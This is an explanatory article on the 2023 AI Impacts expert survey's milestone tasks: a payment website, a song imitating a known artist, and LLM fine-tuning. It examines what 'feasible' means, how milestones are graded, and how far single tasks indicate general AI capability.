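# Milestone Tasks as Measures of AI Progress: Building a Payment Site, Imitating a Known Artist's Song, Fine-Tuning a Language Model

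## The survey and its three tasks

A milestone task is a concrete piece of work whose first completion by an artificial intelligence (AI) system marks a stage in the technology's progress. Forecasters use such tasks because there is no agreed test of when AI has matched people in every area. Two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it is "generally intelligent" because they mean different things by the phrase. With a list of dated milestones, later observers can at least check whether a specific event has happened, such as a program beating the world chess champion.

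AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about milestone tasks three times, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2023, the researchers' pooled answers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that takes payments, produce a song that passes for a known artist's new work, and fine-tune a language model without help.

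A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that its makers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Once trained, it can write text, including computer code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched about a year before the 2023 survey, runs on such a model. By itself, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It issues a command, such as one to open a page or run a program, receives the result, and continues from there. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that people use to compare two models, or the same model before and after a change.

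### Who answered

The team first released its results in a 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues under the same title in October 2025. The survey's design and nearly all the numbers are the same in both versions.

The researchers collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but about 1,600 of the addresses did not work. The first announcements went out on October 5, 2023, and the survey closed on October 24 with 2,778 respondents, or 15% of the people with working addresses. According to AI Impacts' own results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress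 in AI* (2023), respondents include anyone who answered at least one question, though 95% reached the end. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, drawn from only NeurIPS and ICML.

In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took an estimated 16 minutes.

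Only 15% of the invited researchers responded, so they may have been unusual. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking up public information on random samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate. Most such traits had no statistically significant association with predictions about human-level AI. Still, the shortage of industry researchers may matter more for the milestone tasks, because those questions concerned what the best-resourced labs could do, and people inside those labs presumably know more about that. Only 7.6% of respondents reported having given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. This eases the concern that enthusiasts for the subject biased the results, but it also suggests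 that many respondents had little expertise in forecasting.

Each respondent received four of the 39 tasks, so every task drew about 250 estimates, and mostly different people estimated dates for the payment site and the song. The survey asked when each task would become "feasible," meaning roughly that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each task. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. People usually quote the year in which the average reaches 50%.

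### The wording of the three tasks

Thirty-two of the 39 tasks were already on the 2022 list. Many of these involve games, translation or perception, such as beating the best players of Angry Birds, transcribing speech in a noisy room, or recognizing a platypus after seeing a single picture of one. The seven tasks added in 2023 look more like jobs that someone might pay a professional to do. They include building the payment site, fine-tuning the language model, wiring a new house, and finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software. All seven descriptions include some version of the condition that humans give no further input after stating the task. The song task, which has been on the list since 2016, has no such condition.

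For the payment site, the system starts from a set of specifications and must "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing." The description mentions a frontend, which customers see and click on in a browser; a backend, the server software that keeps track of things like orders and accounts; and a secure connection to the service that moves the money. The description does not limit the length or detail of the specifications, and it includes no test for whether the finished site is good enough.

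The song must be "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist." The question's example is a song that experienced listeners can't tell apart from a new one by Taylor Swift. Unlike the payment site task, this one specifies how to judge the result, by whether listeners can tell the difference. (The paper's short label for the task uses "expert listeners," which sounds like a stricter standard than the "experienced" listeners in the question itself.) A neighboring task on the list, composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, explicitly requires a complete audio file. The imitation task does not, though it probably needs one, since listeners are unlikely to mistake anything else for a new Taylor Swift song. The wording also doesn't rule out human help, so it is unclear whether a person could write the lyrics, or generate a hundred songs and submit the best one.

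Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, on a smaller set of data, to change or improve what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general-purpose model on medical notes, for example. In the survey's version, the system receives a one-sentence description of the task. It must then download an open-source language model, which anyone may obtain and modify, and fine-tune it. The result "must improve the performance of the LLM on some predetermined benchmark metric." Because the metric is predetermined, the system can't train a model more or less at random, run twenty benchmarks, and report whichever score rose. But the wording sets no minimum improvement and doesn't specify which benchmark to use.

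Summaries tend to leave out these details. AI Impacts' blog post announcing the results described the song as one that "sounds like it's by e.g. Taylor Swift," which is much easier to achieve than fooling experienced listeners. The same sentence described the song as "entirely" generated by AI, a condition that respondents never saw.

### The forecast dates

In the preprint's abstract, Grace and colleagues list all three tasks among the milestones with at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, five years after the survey. The journal version's abstract mentions only the payment site and the fine-tuning. The song appears further down, among the tasks with at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

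This does not seem to reflect a later date for the song. Neither version of the paper gives the exact 50% year for any of the three tasks, nor does AI Impacts' results page. The paper plots the years as points on a chart, ordered from earliest to latest. In the journal version, the song comes eleventh among the 39 tasks, the payment site fourteenth and the fine-tune eighteenth, so if the payment site and the fine-tune both fall by 2028, the song must as well. Readers who want exact years would have to compute them from the anonymized responses, which the team has made public.

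The song is also the only one of the three tasks with an earlier forecast for comparison. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists 2026 as the 2016 survey's forecast date for the Taylor Swift song, which was then ten years away. By 2023 the forecast was for five years or less. Part of that change may have come between the 2022 and 2023 waves. Grace and colleagues report that, among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the time until a 50% chance of success fell by about 2.4 years on a trimmed average (one that leaves out the most extreme answers). The confidence interval for that drop includes zero, however, so it could be noise. The four venues added in 2023 probably contributed little to the drop, as forecasts for this task from the old and new venues differed by less than a month.

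Only six of the 39 tasks had a 50% date more than ten years away. (The preprint gives the number as four but lists six; the journal version corrects this.) The table below shows those six, the three milestone tasks, and the survey's two measures of general human-level performance.

| Milestone | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Song by a known artist, payment site, fine-tune | 5 or fewer |
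| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | 24 |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 27 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 93 |

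Machine-learning researchers fine-tune models, replicate papers and write new ones, so the forecasts for these tasks are useful to compare. Respondents expected at least seven years to pass between the fine-tune and the replication, and another seven before AI could produce an original paper. The gaps may reflect how the tasks were described. A fine-tune succeeds if one number goes up, a replication has to meet the standards of an established reproducibility challenge, and an original paper has to be good enough for a leading conference, starting from only a one-sentence research question. Respondents seem to have treated the fine-tune as an early step in automating AI research, with most of the work still to come.

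### Every task and every occupation

Discussions of the survey usually compare the dates for individual tasks with those for the two broadest milestones in the table, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI is reached when machines, without help, can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers." FAOL is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and at lower cost than human workers. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it.

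The 1,714 usable answers about HLMI from 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. For FAOL, 774 answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% dates in the 2022 wave were much later, at 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues call the 69-year gap between the two dates surprising and write that they do not know what explains it. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Their chart also dates the full automation of surgeons and AI researchers some time after HLMI, even though HLMI by definition covers everything those workers do. Different people answered the two sets of questions, which may be part of the explanation, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Because the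 pooled dates are inconsistent with one another, it would be a mistake to read the table as a timetable.

The HLMI date gets more attention than the FAOL date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Another article, a white paper from the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, gave neither date but cited two of the individual tasks, the payment site and the fine-tune.

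## What "feasible" means

In the survey, a task is feasible if a lab with top-level resources could get it done in under a year. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to do it. So a respondent who answered 2028 for the payment site was predicting that, by 2028, some leading lab could get such a system working within a year of deciding to build it. The prediction could be right even if nobody ever built one.

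### The parts of the definition

The definition puts no limit on what the lab may spend, so a task that would take a hundred million dollars' worth of computing counts just as much as one a student could finish over a weekend. The feasibility date therefore depends on the leading labs' funding as well as on the state of the technology, and a task can become feasible without any new ideas if investors give those labs more money.

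The year runs from the decision to start until the system works, and presumably includes any research the lab still has to do. The time needed is fairly easy to estimate when the lab only lacks data or engineers, but much harder when it needs a new idea, because nobody can promise to have one by a given date. Because the lab gets a year, a task can be feasible before any system can do it.

Under the clause about choice, respondents were supposed to imagine that the lab goes ahead with the task. In practice, a lab might skip a task because there is no market for the result, its lawyers object, or its staff are busy with something else.

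### Other standards that a system might meet

When people say that AI "can do" a task, they often mean something stronger or weaker than feasibility. The table shows what six standards would require for the payment site.

| Standard | What it requires for the payment site |
|---|---|
| Feasible | A leading lab could produce a system that builds the site within a year of deciding to |
| Demonstrated | Someone has publicly shown an AI system building one |
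| Reliable | The system succeeds with nearly every set of specifications |
| Affordable | Using the system costs less than hiring a developer |
| Legal | The owner may lawfully run the site and take payments through it |
| Widely adopted | Many businesses use such a system |

A system can meet one of these standards and fail the next. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared machine-learning methods designed by AI agents with the best methods designed by people, testing 12 agent setups on six problems. The agents matched or beat the best human method in 10 of the 72 results. Eight of those successes were on a single problem, GoEmotions, and no agent succeeded on three of the six problems. On the ETTh1 dataset, even the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than that of the human method. Agents have therefore shown that they can match the best human designers, but someone who needed a good method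 for a new problem couldn't rely on them to produce it.

A first success may also be very slow. According to *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, a newer model, Fable, finished the related game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. Both results would count equally under the survey's definition.

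The survey's task descriptions are inconsistent about reliability and cost. The task for the strategy game StarCraft II requires beating the best players at least half the time. The payment site and fine-tuning tasks give no success rate, so one respondent may have pictured a system that works once in twenty attempts and another one that almost never fails. HLMI requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people, but the payment site task has no such condition.

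### What a demonstration proves

A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible and that it was feasible somewhat earlier. Suppose a lab starts work in January and presents a finished system in September. In January, the lab was less than a year away from doing the task, so the task was already feasible eight months before the demonstration. If the project had taken three years, the demonstration would show only that the task was feasible by the start of the final year. The task could have become feasible even earlier, because the lab might have been able to start sooner. A demonstration in 2026 therefore can't show whether a forecaster who predicted 2021 was closer than one who predicted 2024.

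The gap may be larger when the people who did the work had modest resources. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes Ataraxos, a program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU and Stanford built on a limited budget. It plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces, and it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to one, with four draws. DeepMind, a far richer lab, had introduced its own Stratego program in 2022. With a year of determined effort, DeepMind could probably have beaten the champion before the universities did. This isn't certain, because Ataraxos owed much of its strength to a second neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are, and DeepMind would have needed an equally good idea.

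The lack of a demonstration is harder to interpret, because its strength as evidence depends on how likely a public demonstration would have been if the task were feasible. Suppose forecasters are 90% sure that a task is feasible, and that many labs want to do it and would announce a success, so a feasible task would have a 95% chance of a public demonstration by now. If there has been none, the probability that the task is feasible falls to about 31% (0.9 × 0.05, divided by the sum of that product and the 0.1 chance that the task isn't feasible). If hardly anyone cares about the task and the chance of a demonstration is only 20%, the probability falls only to about 88%.

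Which tasks people attempt can depend on their tastes. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that a hobbyist's bot repeatedly beat the card game Balatro at its hardest difficulty. If the hobbyist had preferred another game, the public record might not mention Balatro at all, even though AI would be just as good at it.

### The case of Angry Birds

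In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The survey's task is to play new levels of the game better than the best human players. Grace and colleagues told respondents that an annual AI competition has the same goal. In the 2016 wave, the typical respondent gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022. Allowing a year for the work, a lab that wanted to do it should have succeeded by about 2023.

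In Asterisk's 2023 review of the 2016 forecasts, Angry Birds was the only task that AI had failed to achieve by the date at which the experts were 90% sure it would. The 2022 respondents had again picked it as the task AI would achieve soonest, this time with a 50% chance by 2024. In the 2023 wave, it was third earliest of the 39 tasks. Although more than a year had passed between those two waves, Grace and colleagues found that the expected wait for a 50% chance had shrunk by only about 0.2 years, again on a trimmed average.

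People had been trying since at least 2012, when the Angry Birds competition began. Its declared goal, according to Renz in *AIBIRDS*, is an agent that plays at least as well as the best humans. Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) records that forecasters on the prediction site gave AI a 60% chance of winning the 2017 human-versus-machine match, but AI lost. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* credited its professor, the top human scorer, with "saving the honour of mankind." In *AI meets Angry Birds*, published in July 2019, the organizers were still wondering whether AI would win that year (Renz, Ge and colleagues, 2019).

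These failures are some evidence that the game was hard, but weaker evidence about what a leading lab could have done. The runner-up in 2018 was a team of students, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High*. The labs with the most money had little reason to enter, since a program that excels at Angry Birds has little value as a product and DeepMind had already won far more attention by beating champions at Go. Asterisk's review graded what AI had achieved, and by that standard the experts were wrong. Nobody knows whether they were wrong by the survey's own standard, because a leading lab that spent a year on the game might well have won.

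The most informative recent measurement is *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 AI models on 34 levels. For each shot, the models received a screenshot and replied with an angle and a power. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 14 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and six for a program that shot at random. The models had trouble planning a sequence of shots because they didn't predict how the first bird would change the tower for the next one.

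This test differed from the survey's because the levels weren't new, the human wasn't one of the world's best players, and the models were general-purpose, with no special training for the game. A lab that set out to win would probably let a system practice on millions of simulated levels. The models are also well over a year old now. In October 2025, Metaculus' *ai agents vs portal 2* (2024) still listed a related question on when AI would surpass the best Angry Birds players, with a forecast date of January 31, 2026. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public demonstration. The task is very likely feasible, given how well AI now plays other games, but it may stay undemonstrated until someone takes an interest.

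### Models that outsiders have not seen

Even when a lab has a system that can do a task, outsiders may not find out for some time. Labs test new models before releasing them, and they may keep some for their own use because of cost, safety or competition. During that time the task is feasible, but only the lab's staff can know that.

The 2022 survey closed about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The judges in Asterisk's review ruled that ChatGPT achieved five of the survey's milestones, for which respondents had predicted waits of four to ten years. Under the survey's definition, the correct wait was zero, because a leading lab was evidently less than a year from achieving all five, but the review treats it as three months. Respondents who worked elsewhere could have missed this even if they had studied every published model, although they could also have predicted shorter waits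 from what was already public.

If a lab never releases a model, or never tries it on the task, it leaves no public record that the model could do the task. Scorers who look only at public results will then date the milestone too late or miss it.

### Whether to ask about feasibility

The main reason to ask about feasibility is to separate technical progress from business and law. Whether people buy AI-made songs in the style of a famous singer will depend partly on what courts allow and what record companies tolerate, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of either. If the question had been when such songs would be on sale, a late answer could have meant that the respondent doubted the technology or that they expected lawsuits, and readers could not have told which.

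But nobody can observe feasibility directly. *Atari early* (Grace 2020) shows how much judgment a single case can take. One of the 2016 tasks was to outperform professional game testers at all Atari games, without game-specific knowledge. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline at 57 of them. Hundreds more exist, so taken literally the task was not done. But researchers had chosen 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list of suitable games, which suggested that the rest would be no harder. Grace concluded that a rich lab could probably cover all Atari 2600 games within a year, and that the task was more likely than not feasible.

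Three years later, Asterisk's review still listed the Atari task as not achieved. Part of the disagreement may come from the review's paraphrase, which requires beating "the best human Atari players." The professional tester in DeepMind's comparison had practiced each game for only about two hours. The review also covered what AI had already done, whereas Grace was asking what a lab could do.

One alternative is to ask only about events that anyone can check, as Metaculus did with the 2017 match. That question had a clear answer on a known date, but the answer depended on who happened to enter that year, so it was weak evidence about the limits of the technology.

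As a compromise, scorers can also keep the survey's question but count only public achievements and allow a year's lag. For example, someone grading the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, would check only what respondents expected within five and a half years. Any task that was feasible by then could have been finished by the grading date, because the definition allows a lab a year to complete it. Forecasters will still tend to look more optimistic than they were, because this method misses feasible tasks that nobody attempted and results that labs kept private.

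The three milestone tasks have 50% dates no later than 2028, so this rule would mean looking for public demonstrations up to 2029. A lack of demonstrations would be strong evidence against the feasibility of the payment site and the fine-tune, because companies have commercial reasons to attempt both and to advertise a success. It would be weaker evidence against the feasibility of the song, because a lab that could imitate Taylor Swift perfectly might keep that private to avoid a lawsuit.

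## The argument from a single task to general capability

Few people need to know, for its own sake, when AI will first build a payment site. Forecasters ask mainly because they hope to use the task as a proxy, something they can measure that indicates a quantity that is harder to measure, in this case general capability. That use depends on four premises:

1. People can agree on whether an AI system has done the task.
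2. The task requires abilities that carry over to other work.
3. AI masters tasks in a roughly predictable order, so an early one indicates how near the later ones are.
4. Experts judge concrete tasks better than abstract ones.

Not every use of a milestone needs all four. Someone who only wants to identify good forecasters needs people to agree on the outcome, but doesn't need the task to indicate anything else.

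### Agreeing on whether AI has done the task

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, but forecasters use the term in very different ways. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two recent forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date is 2050. Because Benaich doesn't define AGI, nobody can say how much of the 23-year difference comes from different definitions rather than different expectations about the technology.

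Concrete tasks are easier to judge. One of the survey's milestones is playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals, and all three judges in Asterisk's review agreed that it met the milestone, even though Pluribus never entered the tournament.

Scott Alexander, who wrote that review, nevertheless described the grading as "hard and subjective." Resolution means judging by stated criteria whether a forecast event has happened, and it often depends on details that the question's author didn't foresee. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are always "gaming resolution criteria." Benaich's report graded its own ten predictions from the year before as two right, three wrong and five partly right.

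Still, these disputes are narrower than disputes about AGI, because the people involved usually know what would settle them. Anyone who doubts that a program can play all Atari games can ask its makers to run the ones they left out. There's no similar way to settle whether a system is generally intelligent. However, a narrowly worded task may allow solutions that have little to do with why people cared about it.

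### How much a success should change someone's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is broadly capable, able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and an 80% chance that it is narrow. A broadly capable system would succeed at the task 95% of the time. If a narrow system would succeed only 10% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is broadly capable, after it succeeds, is

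(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 70%.

If a narrow system would succeed 80% of the time, the same success raises the probability only to 0.19 / 0.83, or about 23%. The table adds two more cases and shows how a failure would change the probability.

| How often a narrow system succeeds | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 50% | 32% | 2% |
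| 80% | 23% | 6% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

This calculation depends on how much more often a broadly capable system succeeds at the task than a narrow one does, not on how hard the task is for people.

In the 80% row, a success barely changes the belief, while a failure cuts it by more than two thirds. People have interpreted results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar problems, in this lopsided way. In 2025, the post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called that result clear evidence that leading models were far from human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not be evidence of the opposite. In the second half of 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score before 2027 to be about 96.5%. By the post's reasoning, a score like that would remove one piece of evidence against general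 intelligence and add little in favor of it.

### Chess

For much of the 20th century, many AI researchers thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess well. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the field's founders, wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its engineers had tuned for chess. None of this helped it do anything else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular partly in reaction to projects like Deep Blue (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Some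 researchers felt their colleagues were spending too much effort teaching computers to master single tasks.

The founders' mistake is easy to repeat because nobody can look up how often narrow systems would succeed at a task that no machine has done. People estimate it by trying to think of a narrow method. If they can't, they conclude that the task requires general intelligence, even though there may be a narrow method that nobody has found yet.

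Defenders of milestone tasks can reply that this lesson lets skeptics declare any task narrow as soon as a machine does it. They can add that Deep Blue's engineers built it for chess, whereas one large language model may write code, draft essays and answer medical questions. If such a model does a new task without special preparation, it is less likely to be relying on a narrow trick, and something like the 10% row applies.

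This is a good reply for some demonstrations, but it doesn't fit the survey's questions very well, because the lab may spend its year building a system for only that task. A respondent who expects the payment site to be feasible by 2028 might be imagining a general-purpose model or a specialized website builder. The website builder would be much weaker evidence of AI's ability to do other work.

### Goodhart's law

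Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about central banks that tried to steer the economy by controlling a statistic that had previously tracked it. For example, when a school drills its pupils on past exam papers, their scores rise more than their knowledge does, so the scores become a less accurate measure of what they know.

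In the Bayesian example, making a task a target raises the success rate of narrow systems. If labs train hard enough on the task to raise that rate from 10% to 80%, an observer who sees the same success should put the probability that the system is generally capable at 23% instead of 70%. This can happen without cheating, because a company that wants to sell website-building software has good reason to train its model on thousands of practice sites.

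Tasks with clear outcomes are especially exposed to this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. The first two premises are therefore in tension, because the easier it is for people to agree that a system has done a task, the easier it is for a lab to train for it, and the less a success shows about the system's other abilities.

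### Uneven capabilities

A person who can write a working payment system can probably also follow the rules of hangman, but such inferences are unreliable for AI. According to the post about o3, another OpenAI model of the time, o4-mini, couldn't play hangman, although it was built for difficult reasoning problems.

The unevenness was still there in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how recent models did when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested them on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, the models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than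 people.

This unevenness makes it harder to infer research ability from the fine-tuning task. An agent might download a model, train it and raise a benchmark score without knowing which model would be worth training. But weak spots can disappear quickly, as the ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest, so an uneven profile at one moment doesn't prove that the weaker abilities will stay far behind.

### Whether tasks fall in a predictable order

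If the same changes, such as larger models and better training, improve performance on most tasks, models should generally manage easier tasks before harder ones. Some evidence for this comes from METR, which ranks software tasks by how long they take skilled people and finds that models succeed more often on the shorter ones.

But experts have been poor at predicting the order for a more varied list of milestones. Asterisk found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the survey's milestones and the order in which it did. The expected order therefore accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in the actual one. AI has since solved famous open mathematical problems, which the 2023 respondents placed decades away, but no one has publicly shown it achieving the Angry Birds milestone, which they expected to be among the first.

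*hurtling through 2026* gives another example. By August 2026, several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet according to two AI models the author consulted, no system could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best human-written ones.

The low correlation may exaggerate the problem. Only nine of the 32 milestones had happened when Asterisk did its review, and ChatGPT achieved five of those at once, so there was little order to predict. Respondents may also have misjudged an order that did exist. Someone who ranks tasks by a measured property, as METR does, could do better than someone who ranks them by intuition.

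Even a correct order doesn't show how far apart the tasks are. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. A task's difficulty for AI hardly increases as the time it takes people rises from two minutes to 30, but it climbs steadily outside that range. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who sees AI fine-tune a model can't assume that replicating a paper will take another seven years just because the survey's respondents placed the tasks seven years apart.

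### Whether experts judge concrete tasks better

The survey's median dates for every task and for every occupation were already 77 years apart in the 2016 wave, at 2061 and 2138. Researchers whose answers change that much with the wording probably don't have firm opinions on the matter, and it's natural to hope that they have firmer ones about specific tasks.

Concrete questions may produce smaller disagreements mainly because they concern nearer events. An example in Asterisk suggests this, though one example can't settle the matter. When the survey asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images, respondents said 2020. When it asked for the probability by 2026, they said 50%. The two dates are only six years apart, but measured from 2016 they imply waits of four and ten years, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio for human-level AI was only slightly higher, at 2.7, with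 waits of 45 and 122 years.

Experts also don't necessarily know the state of the art just because a task is concrete. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus had done it. Many of them work on problems such as computer vision or robot arms and may have paid no attention to poker.

Expertise seems to help somewhat. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked various groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. But Todd's comparison doesn't show whether those experts would do better on concrete questions than on abstract ones, and nobody can grade a forecast of general AI before it arrives.

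It is easier to defend the weaker premise that concrete forecasts let people discover their mistakes sooner. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time had the same success rate on tasks of about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that seven weeks later METR's estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, and her forecast already looked much too conservative. If she had predicted only the arrival of AGI, she might have waited years to learn anything about her accuracy.

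### Bundles of tasks

Requiring the same system to do several different tasks makes a narrow success less likely. Metaculus has two long-running questions of this kind. One of them, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a system that can do well on the SAT mathematics section, interpret ambiguous sentences, explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after limited practice, and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both.

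The other question concerns "general" AI and is harder. The forecasting site Manifold reproduces its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, including images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, when connected to suitable robotic equipment;
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
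- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

It must also be a single system that could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress on the car. This is meant to exclude a chess program, a chatbot and a robot packaged together. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it qualifies, or when a majority of a three-person committee decides that it does.

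Success at several tasks is stronger evidence of general capability than success at one. If a narrow system does each of four tasks 80% of the time, and its successes are independent, it does all four only 41% of the time, compared with 81% for a broadly capable system. Success at all four would then raise the estimated probability that a system is broadly capable from 20% to 33%, while success at one would raise it to 23%. The real gain could be smaller because successes probably aren't independent. A lab that trains its model for one task on a published list may well train it for the rest.

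The drawback is that the date depends on the last requirement to be met, which may not be the most interesting one. A system could meet every other condition of the general question and still not qualify until robots can handle small car parts. Each requirement also adds room for disagreement about how the question should resolve. Most of the requirements are short tasks, so a system might meet them all without being able to run a project for a month.

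In October 2025 the median dates were October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. In the second half of 2026, they were September 3, 2027 (with a middle half from September 2026 to November 2029) and November 8, 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036). The date for the general system had become more than two and a half years earlier, and the date for the weakly general system about six weeks earlier. In 2023 Asterisk had noted that the two dates usually moved together, and took this as a sign that they reflected AI progress in general. They may have moved differently this time because forecasters now think the weaker system is feasible or nearly so, and are mostly guessing when somebody will bother to run and publish the tests. Asterisk quotes a Metaculus user who had raised this concern years earlier.

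### Tests of substitution for workers

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an "employment test" in which AI would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Observers could track progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

An employment test covers parts of a job that no one would think to put in a task description, such as noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. Goodhart's law is also less of a concern, because an AI that does the whole job to pass the test has shown the ability the test is meant to measure. However, employment also depends on wages, laws and customers' preferences. The test may also give little warning, since the evidence arrives when jobs are already changing.

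The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids some of these problems by asking about a hypothetical choice. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the "Automated Coder" milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This covers everything software engineers do at such a company, not just one project like the payment site, and unlike Nilsson's test it doesn't require any layoffs.

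No company is likely to make that choice just to settle a forecast, so the group has to infer the date from other evidence. One method in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

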